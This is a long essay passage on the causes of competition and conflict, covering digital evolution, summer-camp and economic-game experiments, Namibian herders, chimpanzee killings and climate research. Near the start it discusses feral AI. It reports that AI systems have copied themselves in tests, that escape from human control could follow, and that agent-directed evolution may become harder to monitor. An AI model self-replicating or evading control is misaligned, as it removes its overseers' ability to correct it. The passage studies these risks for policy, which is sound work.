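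Parasites soon appeared. They were only 45 instructions long because they had lost their copying code, and they used a neighbour's instead. Their shorter length let them copy themselves faster. They could not reproduce without hosts, so they became rare again when hosts did, much as hawks stop spreading once they mostly meet other hawks. Some hosts then became immune. Others became hyper-parasites, which took over the processing time of any parasite that tried to use them. Programs that could copy themselves only in cooperation with similar neighbours appeared later, followed by cheats that inserted themselves between the cooperators and exploited their cooperation.

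The programs in Tierra had no motives or intelligence, so they show that cheating and exploitation can evolve without either when selection rewards only copying. Cooperation also evolved, but cheats later exploited it. Because the programs ran in a sealed simulation and had no customers, they are better evidence about feral AI than about AI that companies sell.

The two sides differ most on how near such a situation might be. Müller and colleagues reply to Boudry that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, an ability that would make it easier for them to get out of human control. They also warn in the original paper that attempts to control reproduction will favour whatever escapes the control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks people could probably never eradicate feral AI completely. He predicts a lasting arms race, like the one between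 computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He acknowledges in a footnote that humans were an exception when they drove several species of large animal to extinction, in a contest between one very intelligent species and several unintelligent ones. He thinks well-behaved AI systems would protect people from losing a similar contest, so his optimism depends on domestication having worked for those systems.

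Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection will shape superintelligent AI systems, partly because such systems might plan their own successors. But those plans would not necessarily serve people. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a theoretical comparison of kinds of evolution, finds that "agent-directed" evolution, in which a system steers its own improvement, can adapt much faster than Darwinian evolution. It also warns that agent-directed evolution could become harder to monitor and control, particularly when the evaluation is flawed.

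Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry less about what to do than about theory. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry distrusts the principle because refusing a technology also harms people, and he blames it for delaying a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He would still ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

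Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to tell when a system has moved from breeding towards an ecosystem. They propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether something produces variation, such as rewriting or further training;
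- whether rewards, engagement, market performance or evasion select among the variants;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other parts of the outside world.

Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's lineage, and would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. Despite their paper's title, these limits are mostly yes-or-no conditions, and they do not say how much variation or selection is too much. Pilgrim and colleagues' market had inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents could not copy themselves or reach the outside world. Accuracy in that market fell to 10%, yet a regulator who checked only for self-copying would have approved it.

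## Experiments on people: personality, scarcity and rules

Muir's hens took several generations to become peaceful, but people can change their behaviour within an afternoon when an experimenter changes the prize or the rules. Because their genes and characters stay the same, these experiments can test whether competition comes from selfish motives, from scarcity or from institutions.

### Contested prizes at a summer camp

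In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a summer camp for 22 boys aged 11 and 12 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. Sherif wanted the boys to be as alike as possible. Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave* describes them as white, Protestant, healthy and well adjusted, from middle-class homes with two parents. If boys like these quarrelled, unusual temperaments or old grudges would be unlikely causes.

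*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes how researchers posed as camp staff and let two groups of boys, the Rattlers and the Eagles, form separately. They then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests. Each boy in the winning group would get a medal and a four-bladed knife, and the losers would get nothing. At first the winners gave three cheers for the losers. But on the first evening of the tournament, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag after losing the tug-of-war. The Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin the next night, and the Eagles raided back and filled socks with rocks in case of another attack. By the end, neither group wanted to eat in the same hall as the other.

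Shared meals and a film did not reconcile them. The hostility faded after the staff staged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a stalled food truck. Sherif favoured the explanation that groups become hostile when each can reach its goal only at the other's expense, and make peace when they need something they can only get together. The psychologist Donald Campbell later named this "realistic conflict theory". Sherif's view of human nature was close to the opposite of premise 1. *Gina Perry's The Lost Boys and Lord of the Flies* quotes Perry's summary of his view, that people are inherently good and a bad environment sets groups against each other.

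The knives cannot explain all of the rivalry, because it began before the boys had seen them. Both groups had been pressing the staff for a baseball game against the other. When the Rattlers heard strangers playing on the ball field they regarded as theirs, they treated it as an intrusion. The field was scarce too, since both groups wanted it, but the requests for opponents suggest that the boys also wanted to beat someone. Sherif had no comparison camp with two groups and no prizes, so nobody can say how much hostility the prizes added.

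To keep the contest going, the staff also adjusted the scores for events such as cabin inspection so that neither side lost hope, and arranged the final treasure hunt so that the Eagles would win. Two homesick boys had already left the Eagles, and the researchers feared that a defeat would break up the group.

An earlier camp, which Sherif ran in New York State in 1953, makes the result harder to interpret. The psychologist Gina Perry interviewed former campers and staff. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) describes a senior counsellor calling a winning team "soft" after it congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship. Some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. The boys accused the staff of favouritism instead, and one boy found a notebook full of observations about the groups. Sherif and colleagues gave a similar account, saying they stopped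 the study because the boys had blamed the camp administration for the friction.

Bazar writes that conflict was building among the 1953 boys when they discovered the set-up, so they were not simply immune to rivalry. But they had spent their first days together and made friends before the researchers split them up, whereas the Rattlers and Eagles formed apart. For the 1954 camp, Sherif's assistant O. J. Harvey also picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. The camps therefore differed in several ways, including the boys' friendships, their suspicion of the staff and their personalities. A reviewer in Australian Book Review found Perry's reading of Sherif "a little ungenerous", and nothing Perry reports changes the fact that a flag was burned. But her evidence does count against the idea that a contested prize is enough by itself to make two groups of boys hate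 each other.

Another repetition of the study supports Sherif on a narrower point. Lutfy Diab divided 18 boys in Beirut into two teams, each with five Christians and four Muslims. Fighting soon broke out between the teams rather than between Christians and Muslims, so a contest only days old had mattered more than a religious division the boys had grown up with.

### Favouritism with nothing scarce

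In experiments published in 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues studied group behaviour without a tournament, prizes or even group life. They told schoolboys aged 14 and 15 in Bristol that they belonged to one of two groups. In one experiment, they said the groups were based on whether the boys preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but they had actually assigned the boys at random. Each boy then sat alone and divided small sums of money between two others, never himself, knowing only their code numbers and groups.

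One set of choices ran along a row of thirteen pairs. These are the two ends and the middle:

| | Left end | Middle | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a boy in his own group | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Points for a boy in the other group | 1 | 13 | 25 |

A boy who wanted the most for his own group, or the largest total for both groups, would choose the right end. A boy who cared about fairness would choose the middle. Only a boy who wanted his group to be ahead by as much as possible would choose the left end, where his own group gets the least. The boys' choices tended towards a larger lead, although they also cared about fairness, which moved their choices back towards the middle. Nothing was scarce in the usual sense, since both groups could have had more, and some boys gave up part of their own group's money to stay ahead.

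This is a problem for realistic conflict theory if the theory claims that groups discriminate only when they compete for a prize. It is less of a problem if the theory is about hostility, since Tajfel's boys took a few points off strangers' payments but showed no open hostility such as flag burning.

The main weakness of the experiment is that each boy knew others were dividing money too, and may have favoured his own group because he expected its members to favour him in return. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and their colleagues tested this explanation in 1993 by telling participants that their own payment was fixed whatever anyone else decided. The favouritism largely disappeared. On this reading, the boys used the group label to guess who would return a favour, and were indirectly serving their own interests.

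In a 2003 review, Tim Wildschut and his colleagues pooled laboratory experiments, mostly on the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups playing against groups were much more competitive than individuals playing against individuals, even when the payoffs were the same. Researchers have suggested that people fear groups more than they fear individuals, that group members encourage one another's greed, and that members feel a duty to do well for their own side, as the purchasing officers did in 2020. People who compete out of duty need not be selfish, but the experiments do not show how much of the effect duty explains.

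### Scarce pasture in Namibia

Sherif and Tajfel varied prizes and group labels. To study scarcity, researchers need people who have lived with different amounts of something they depend on, for reasons unrelated to their characters. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, found such people among herders who use common grazing land in southern Namibia.

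*Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013), a working-paper version of the study, reports that the region's two areas have different soils. One area grows 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in a season and the other grows less than 100, although their population densities are about the same. Everyone in the study belonged to the same ethnic group, spoke the same language and practised Christianity. Hardly anyone had moved between the areas, so it is unlikely that nastier people had ended up on the poorer land.

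The researchers recruited 60 herders from each area and paired them anonymously. Each herder received 10 Namibian dollars and could pay one dollar to destroy five of the partner's. Herders could not gain money by doing this and would not meet the same partner again. In the area with poor pasture, 40% paid to destroy their partner's money, compared with 23% in the area with good pasture.

Some of the destroyers may have been hitting back in advance. After choosing, each herder told the researchers whether he or she expected the partner to destroy money, and the answers divide the sample as follows:

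| Share who destroyed the partner's money | Good pasture | Poor pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the partner to destroy | 69% | 93% |
| Did not expect it | 7% | 22% |

The percentages imply that about 16 herders on good pasture and 15 on poor pasture expected an attack. Herders on poor land were therefore no more suspicious than the others, but they were more willing to destroy money whatever they expected. If the answers were honest, this is evidence against Hobbes's diffidence as an explanation of the difference between the areas. Some may not have been, because a herder who had just destroyed a stranger's money had a reason to say he feared the same treatment.

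The same people also played a three-player public goods game. Each player could contribute up to ten dollars and keep the rest. Every dollar contributed paid half a dollar to each of the three players, so the contributor lost half a dollar and the group as a whole gained half a dollar. Herders on poor pasture contributed about the same share of their money (47%) as those on good pasture (about 45%). Long exposure to scarcity apparently made people more willing to hurt one another but no less willing to cooperate.

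The result for destruction comes from only 24 people in one area and 14 in the other. The difference was statistically significant in a test for more destruction on poor pasture, but the result would have been less convincing in a test for a difference in either direction. Because there were only two areas, something other than pasture quality might explain the difference. For instance, two-thirds of livestock owners on good land kept cattle, compared with about one in eight on poor land.

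The study also supports a different version of the scarcity account from Hume's. Hume's version is that people compete because there is too little for everyone. In the game, players from both areas had exactly the same money at stake, and destroying it gave no one a larger share. So scarcity cannot have led them to destroy money by giving them a reason to compete for those ten dollars. If scarcity was the cause, it worked by changing what the herders wanted or regarded as acceptable. It may, for instance, have made them more spiteful.

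Experiments that create a shortage within the game have given mixed results. Prediger and colleagues cite studies in which university students took less from a shared resource when it was scarce, and one in which people living in a Colombian watershed cooperated less after a severe shortage. When a shared stock is close to running out, it can make sense to hold back, or to take what remains if one expects others to take it.

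### The name of the game and the rules of the game

In 2004, the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross compared the effects of personality and situation on cooperation. They asked resident advisers in Stanford University dormitories to name students who were especially likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and others who were especially likely to defect. Both groups then played seven rounds for money. The researchers called the game the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others, and changed nothing else.

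About a third of the players cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two-thirds in the Community Game. The students' reputations made no detectable difference, though the advisers had expected them to. Liberman and her colleagues found similar results among trainee pilots in the Israeli air force, whose instructors made the predictions.

This is striking evidence against the view that cooperative people cooperate and selfish people defect. It is weaker evidence that personality does not matter, because the samples were small enough to miss a modest effect, and an adviser who sees a student in the corridor may be a poor judge of how that student plays for money. Changing a game's name also differs from changing an institution, because the payoffs stay the same.

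The name probably changes each player's guess about what the other will do. In 2012 Tore Ellingsen and his colleagues repeated the comparison, but in one version the second player saw the first player's move before choosing, and there the effect of the name disappeared. Many people are willing to cooperate with someone who cooperates, so a friendly name can help two such players do so when neither knows what the other will do. It would have little effect on a player who meant to defect anyway.

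In public goods experiments published in 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter changed a rule of the game. The same people played ten rounds in which they could only contribute their money or keep it, and ten in which they could also pay to reduce the earnings of other group members. Contributions fell steadily without punishment, but when it was allowed, groups that kept the same members came close to contributing everything. The players' motives were the same in both halves, so the rule must explain the difference.

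When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities around the world in 2008, some players punished people who had contributed more than they had. In cities where this was common, the power to punish increased cooperation much less. The same rule can therefore affect people differently depending on their expectations or their ideas about who deserves punishment.

### Markets, mice and forty-five experiments

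A market is also an institution, and it makes people compete. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered students in Bonn a choice between ten euros and the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. The laboratory would otherwise have killed the mice as surplus stock, so refusing the money saved one. Of the students who decided alone, 46% took the money. Other students traded in a market, where the seller's mouse was killed if a buyer and a seller agreed on how to split twenty euros. With one buyer and one seller, 72% of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for ten euros or less. With several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76%.

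Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In a market, a trader shares the guilt with a partner, sees others trading and may reason that someone else will make the deal anyway. But the traders had many chances to agree to a price, while students deciding alone made only one decision. Björn Bartling, Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later argued that repetition explains the difference, because people who face the same choice repeatedly become more willing to take the money even without a market.

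This dispute shows how much a result can depend on how one team designs its experiment. To study this problem, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They required each design to include a competitive version and a control. They chose 50 of the 95 submissions at random, and 45 of those were ready in time. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 designs.

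The designs had little in common. One team paid people for each puzzle they claimed to have solved. The competitive version added a bonus for claiming more than a rival, so lying made winning more likely. Another team had people position sliders on a screen, then asked how much of fifty pence they would give to charity. In the competitive version, the best of 25 people at the slider task won ten pounds. A third team gave players symbolic medals, then let them raise or lower one another's money.

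On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The average person in a competitive condition behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of people who weren't competing.

Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied from design to design with a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten and worsen it by more than 0.2 in about one in four. Four of the individual experiments showed clear harm and one showed a clear benefit. A researcher who picked one of the 45 designs at random could expect a result anywhere between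 −0.48 and 0.31, so even a careful experiment like Falk and Szech's is weak evidence by itself about competition in general.

The rules account predicts that competition will do more harm where dishonest or selfish behaviour helps a person to win. Such behaviour helped in 26 of the designs and not in the other 19. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups, but they warn that they had too few designs to detect one reliably. They also found no clear effect among the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly. All the participants were competing online against strangers for small sums, which is a different kind of pressure from that on a salesman who may lose his job to a colleague.

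### Habits formed at work

These experiments last an hour or a few weeks, but institutions may work more slowly, by training people in habits. Andreas Leibbrandt, Uri Gneezy and John List looked for such an effect in 2013 among fishermen in north-eastern Brazil. Men who fish on the lake work alone in small boats, while those who fish at sea need larger boats and a crew. The researchers had both groups throw balls into a bucket and let each man choose between a fixed sum for every success and a larger sum paid only if he beat an opponent.

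The lake fishermen chose to compete far more often. The difference emerged with experience. Men who had fished alone for years were more competitive than beginners on the lake, while long-serving sea fishermen were less competitive than beginners at sea. This pattern makes it less likely that competitive men simply chose the lake, though a competitive man might have tried the sea, disliked sharing the catch and left. Choosing a contest over a safe payment harms nobody, so the study measures a taste for competition rather than selfish behaviour.

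In a wider comparison in 2005, Joseph Henrich and a large team of anthropologists and economists ran experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They mainly used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing.

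No society behaved like that, but they differed widely. Among the Machiguenga, who farm in family groups in the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was about a quarter of the money. In Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose men hunt whales in large crews, it was slightly more than half. Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where they gained more from working with people outside the family. A person's age, sex or wealth did not consistently predict their offer.

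The link with markets conflicts with the idea that trading makes people selfish, though it may mean only that people who trade learn to deal fairly with strangers. With 15 societies, one or two unusual cases can shift the result, and the researchers themselves ranked the societies on how far each depended on markets and cooperation. The Lamalerans also weren't assigned to whaling at random, and a people with strong norms of sharing may be better able to hunt whales in the first place.

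### What people bring with them

Still, some people do seem to be more selfish than others, and to stay that way. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand had more than a thousand people play several economic games online. Those who were generous in one game tended to be generous in the others, and many of them behaved similarly when they played again months later.

Twin studies suggest the differences are partly genetic. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes. Doubling that extra resemblance gives an estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that genetic differences explain. Suppose identical twins' gifts to charity correlate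 at 0.3 and fraternal twins' at 0.2. The estimated heritability is then 2 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 20%.

In 2009, David Cesarini and his colleagues measured how much Swedish twins gave to charity and estimated that genetic differences explained about 20% of the variation. In an earlier study of Swedish and American twins, they had estimated between 10% and 20% for trust, measured by how much money a player gave to a stranger who might return some of it. Much of the remaining variation is found even between identical twins raised together. Part of that is probably noise, since a person may give more on one day than on another, so lasting generosity may be more heritable than a single decision suggests.

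These results support premise 1 less than they seem to, because heritability measures differences between people. If natural selection had given everyone the same selfish drive, its heritability in twin studies would be zero, since there would be no differences to explain. And even if one person in five were born greedy, some rules might still push the other four into a bidding war. Twin studies show that differences in generosity are partly genetic, but they cannot show where people's shared motives come from or how much competition those motives cause.

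Temperament may also be less consistent than the online games suggest. Prediger and colleagues found that herders who destroyed a stranger's money tended, if anything, to contribute more than others to the public good. The researchers suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, but turn spiteful when there is nothing more to gain and they might fall behind.

The desire for status, which is related to the fear of falling behind, is the best case for the motive account. Status is scarce by nature. A growing economy can give every family in a town a bigger house, but only one family can have the biggest. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned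 $200,000. About half chose the lower salary that put them ahead of others. They were answering a questionnaire, and people might choose differently with a real salary. However, Tajfel's boys also gave up real money to get a lead, although the money was not their own.

Herders in the Namibian study area, where livestock bring status as well as food and income, showed a similar pattern. The third of each group with the largest herds destroyed less than the third with the smallest, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who did not live mainly from farming.

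Plenty would not end competition for rank, because if every herd doubled in size, the order of the herders would stay the same. Here the scarcity depends on the motive. If nobody cared about rank, it would not matter that only one person can be first. Hobbes was therefore right to list glory as a separate cause of quarrel. But a desire for status does not always lead to harm. A herder can gain standing by lending animals to his neighbours in a drought, if they admire generosity more than large herds.

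### Where human participants stop being enough

Liberman, Falk and Szech, and Huber and colleagues all assigned people to conditions at random, so the groups they compared had a similar mix of greed, kindness and ambition. If one group behaved worse, the cause must be how the experiment treated it. These designs can show that the same motives lead to different behaviour under different rules, but not that the behaviour would occur without those motives, because all the participants already had them.

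The Namibian figures show why this matters:

| Share who destroyed money | Plentiful pasture | Scarce pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with human motives | 23% | 40% |
| Participants without them | Unknown | Unknown |

Scarcity might add about 17 percentage points to the rate at which any kind of participant destroys money, or it might multiply an existing tendency to spite by 1.7. In the second case, a participant with no spite would destroy nothing, however poor the pasture. Both fit the first row equally well. The second seems more likely here, because a participant without spite would have had no reason to destroy the money.

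In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, players such as the two hospitals have reason to defect even without a selfish motive. Theory predicts what belongs in the second row for games of this kind. Testing this prediction requires participants that neither inherited human motives nor learned them from human writing.

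## Evidence from animals, prehistory, climate and shared resources

Chimpanzees have learned nothing from human writing, but they share most of our ancestry, so they can't show how a participant without inherited motives would behave. They do risk more than anyone in a laboratory. A chimpanzee can be killed at the edge of its territory, whereas a herder in the Namibian game could lose five dollars to a stranger. Evidence from outside the laboratory also covers much longer periods. Primatologists have followed some communities for about fifty years, skeletons preserve injuries for thousands of years, and a few villages have kept written rules for their pastures since the fifteenth century.

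The causes are hard to separate, though, as they were with ventilator prices in 2020, because researchers can't assign drought to some countries and rain to others, and forests with plenty of fruit usually also have plenty of chimpanzees.

### Killing among chimpanzees

Some anthropologists have argued that chimpanzees kill one another because people have disturbed them, for example by clearing forest or giving them food. Others think killing is an evolved strategy, which spread because killers gained land, food or mates. *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) tested both explanations on records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative. Chimpanzees had killed in 15 of the 18 chimpanzee communities. Observers saw 58 killings, inferred 41 and suspected another 53.

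Human disturbance does not seem to explain the killings. The highest rate was at Ngogo, a little-disturbed site in Uganda's Kibale National Park where nobody had ever fed the chimpanzees, and there were no killings at Bossou, the site that people had altered most. Communities killed more if they had more adult males and lived at higher density, and a model with these two variables had 6.8 times as much support as one with three measures of human impact. Most victims belonged to another community, and in attacks between communities the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders eight to one. This fits the Hawk-Dove model, in which aggression spreads when a fight is unlikely to hurt the attacker.

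The evidence against human disturbance as an explanation for the killings is stronger than the evidence for either population density or the number of males. When Wilson and colleagues left out Ngogo, only density had a clear effect, and when they added bonobos or the suspected killings, only the number of males did.

Chimpanzees killed each other more where population density was higher. This fits poorly with the scarcity account, because Wilson and colleagues treat high density as a sign of plentiful food. Ngogo's productive forest supported 4.5 chimpanzees per square kilometre, compared with 0.37 on the dry savanna at Fongoli in Senegal. But even a productive forest can be short of food for each animal once the population has grown to fill it, and productive land is also more worth taking.

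Ngogo's chimpanzees benefited greatly from taking their neighbours' land. They killed 21 of these neighbours between 1998 and 2008, and in 2009 they moved into an area where many of the victims had lived, which enlarged their territory by 22%. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. At the earlier rates, a female who lived to 50 could expect to raise 2.2 offspring to the age of three, compared with 7.4 at the later rates.

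This compares the same community at different times, so the improvement might have had another cause. Wood and colleagues checked the most obvious one, a better supply of fruit, and found that the share of trees in fruit had not risen. Infants may also have survived better because the neighbours who might have killed them were dead. Either way, killing at Ngogo was a selfish trait in the biologists' sense. The raiders may not have been thinking of offspring, and the benefits went to the whole community, whose own males had fathered all the young.

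### The Ngogo community divides

The Ngogo chimpanzees later turned on one another. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a community that had been cohesive for two decades began to polarise in 2015 and had split into two groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of one group made 24 attacks on the other and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The attackers came from the smaller group, which had 83 members at the time of the split, compared with 107 in the other, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026).

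Many of the attackers had groomed, fed and patrolled with their victims for years. Their inherited dispositions were the same before and after the split, so a disposition to kill cannot by itself explain why they began killing these particular animals. A new boundary between "us" and "them" had formed without language, religion or ethnicity. As with the boys at Robbers Cave, membership of a group only a few years old was enough to determine who was an enemy.

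Researchers are unsure why the boundary formed. The polarisation coincided with a change in the male hierarchy, and it came a year after the deaths of several males who may have linked the two sides. In Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026), Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 comparison, suggested that competition over territory or places rich in food might have played a part. Aaron Sandel, who led the study of the split, said his initial hunch was that food had not been short, and his team is still investigating. There is little to compare the split with, because the only other one reported happened in the 1970s at Gombe in Tanzania, where researchers had been handing out bananas.

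### Why bonobos kill less

In 92 years of bonobo observations, counting each community's years separately, Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing. At the average chimpanzee rate, there would have been about 21 observed or inferred killings. Bonobos had a clearly lower rate than the chimpanzees of eastern Africa, but not a clearly lower rate than those of western Africa, which also kill rarely.

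The usual explanation starts with food. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where food is more plentiful and more evenly spread, and they do not share it with gorillas. Females can therefore stay together all year, while chimpanzee females often have to scatter when fruit is short. According to *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, females who stay together may have been able to choose gentler mates and form coalitions against aggressive males. Over generations, this would have selected for gentler males. Steady food may also make an attack riskier. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that a steady food supply lets chimpanzees travel in larger mixed parties, so neighbours meet on more equal terms.

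On this account, scarcity determines how many companions an ape has with it today, and over a much longer period it has shaped what apes inherit.

In one study, though, male bonobos were aggressive more often than male chimpanzees. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed 12 male bonobos in the Congo and 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe. A typical male bonobo was involved in an aggressive act about once every four hours, and a typical male chimpanzee about once every twelve. The ratio was similar for acts involving physical contact. In both species, males who made more physical attacks also mated more often with females who appeared fertile.

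Mouginot and colleagues suggest that male chimpanzees fight less often than male bonobos because their fights are more dangerous. Chimpanzees had allies in 13% of the attacks they made, compared with 1% for bonobos, and a male who provokes a rival with allies may be killed. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, doubling the harm from an injury would cut the share of hawks from 40% to 20%. A male chimpanzee also needs the other males of his community to help defend its territory, so fighting with them leaves him weaker against other communities. *Origins of violence*, a broader comparison of primates, likewise finds that species with frequent mild aggression have no greater potential to kill.

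Abundant food can also bring rivals together. Neighbouring bonobo groups meet more often at such times and may groom each other and share food, but they also compete over the same trees. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2024 four females and a male chased a female from another group out of a fruiting tree and attacked her. Members of the attackers' group then carried off her 52-day-old infant, which died the next day. None of the attackers seems to have targeted the infant, and one female tried to nurse it, so its death resulted from a fight over food, or near it, and was hardly the kind of deliberate killing seen in chimpanzees.

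Zoo keepers feed both chimpanzees and bonobos, so comparing the species in zoos helps separate the effects of food scarcity from those of inheritance. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, studied 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in how often the two species were aggressive. But male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female ones, while male and female bonobos were about equal, and female bonobos directed more aggression at males than female chimpanzees did. Because these differences persisted despite regular meals, inherited dispositions explain who attacks whom better than present scarcity does, although groups of the same species also varied a great deal.

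Inheritance probably explains some of the difference in killing as well. Chimpanzees killed more where they lived at higher densities, but two of the bonobo communities in the 2014 comparison also lived at high densities and neither had a recorded killing. Males made up 92% of the participants in chimpanzee killings, although females in the same forest need food at least as much. Something similar may be true of people. In its 2019 study of homicide, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime found that about nine in ten suspects worldwide were men. Men and women in the same town face much the same shortages, so scarcity alone can't explain the gap, though differences in upbringing may contribute to it.

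### Did people always fight over food?

The archaeologist Steven LeBlanc thinks that scarcity has kept people at war for most of their existence. In *Constant Battles* (2003), written with Katherine Register, he argued that human populations nearly always grow until they outrun their food supply, damage the land and then fight their neighbours for more. Even a population that grows by only 0.5% a year doubles in about 140 years, so a valley with twice the food its people need will be full within about six generations. LeBlanc studied the American Southwest, where many people moved into large, defensible villages in the late thirteenth century as the climate worsened.

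His critics doubt that war was constant, and they also doubt his account of its cause. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that signs of war are rare in most of the archaeological record from before people settled down, and that writers who claim otherwise rely on a few violent sites. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers. A lone attacker committed more than half of them, and most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes or similar causes. Few people would call such killings war. But nearly half of the 148 came from a single society, and many of these foragers had already had contact with governments that discouraged raiding.

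The skeletal remains are consistent with both views. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* reviews some of the oldest cases, including a cemetery at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan that is at least 13,400 years old. Some researchers link the injuries there to territorial disputes in an unstable climate. At Nataruk in Kenya, the original team identified the victims of a massacre about 10,000 years ago, but other specialists replied that some of the damage to the bones happened after death. Many killings also can't be detected from skeletons, because a wound such as an arrow through the stomach may leave no mark on bone.

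In *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California* (2016), Mark Allen and his colleagues used records of thousands of burials, dating from roughly 1,500 to 200 years ago. A sample this large from one region allows a better test than a few famous graves. They tested whether injuries were more common where food was scarce or where societies were politically complex, with leaders who could order people to fight. They measured scarcity with satellite estimates of plant growth, and complexity with scores based on anthropologists' descriptions of the region's peoples.

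Wounds from sharp weapons, mostly arrows, were more common where plant growth was lower, and scarcity predicted them better than political complexity did. Skull injuries from blunt weapons were not linked to either, perhaps because they came from a different kind of fight. The result therefore supports the scarcity account for sharp-weapon violence only. The measure of scarcity is rough, because it relies on modern satellite measurements of plant growth and people cannot eat most plants. The study also compared different places, and those with less plant growth may have differed in other ways.

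The Californian pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* (McCool, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) compared societies around the world. Among foragers, and among people who combined foraging with some farming, violence was highest in productive, uniform environments. Among farming and industrial peoples, it was higher where resources were scarce and patchy, according to the summary of this research in *US homicide rates increase when resources are scarce and unequally distributed*.

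Like the chimpanzees, the foragers in this comparison killed more in richer places. Californian foragers stored acorns through the winter, so they may have behaved more like farmers, who have a harvest to lose and can starve if it fails. If so, the total amount of food matters less than whether anyone can gain by seizing it. A family with a full granary is worth raiding even in a poor valley, while people who pick berries as they need them have no store to steal.

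### Hot years and dry years

Researchers can compare the same place in different years instead of comparing rich places with poor ones. A country's mountains, borders and colonial history barely change from year to year, so they can't explain why it had more violence in a hot year than in a cool one. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) combined 60 studies and relied largely on such comparisons. Its median estimates were that violence between individuals rose by 4% and conflict between groups by 14% for each standard deviation of change towards warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall.

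These percentages are relative to the usual rate. If a region has a 10% chance of conflict between groups in an ordinary year, a 14% rise makes it 11.4%, so a thousand bad years would include 114 with conflict instead of 100. Even if the estimate is right, then, most bad years pass without a conflict. Something other than the weather, such as the government's ability to deliver grain or the presence of armed groups, must largely determine which bad years have one.

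In *One effect to rule them all*, a group of 26 researchers (Buhaug, Nordkvelle et al., 2014) disputed the estimate. They attributed the apparent agreement among studies to the way Hsiang and colleagues had selected and combined them. Several of the studies relied on overlapping records of the same wars, so counting each as separate evidence exaggerates how much evidence there is. Hsiang and colleagues also averaged very different events, from civil wars in Africa to land invasions in Brazil. If drought encouraged one kind of conflict but had no effect on another, the average would describe neither. After making changes to address some of these problems, the researchers found the evidence "mixed and inconclusive".

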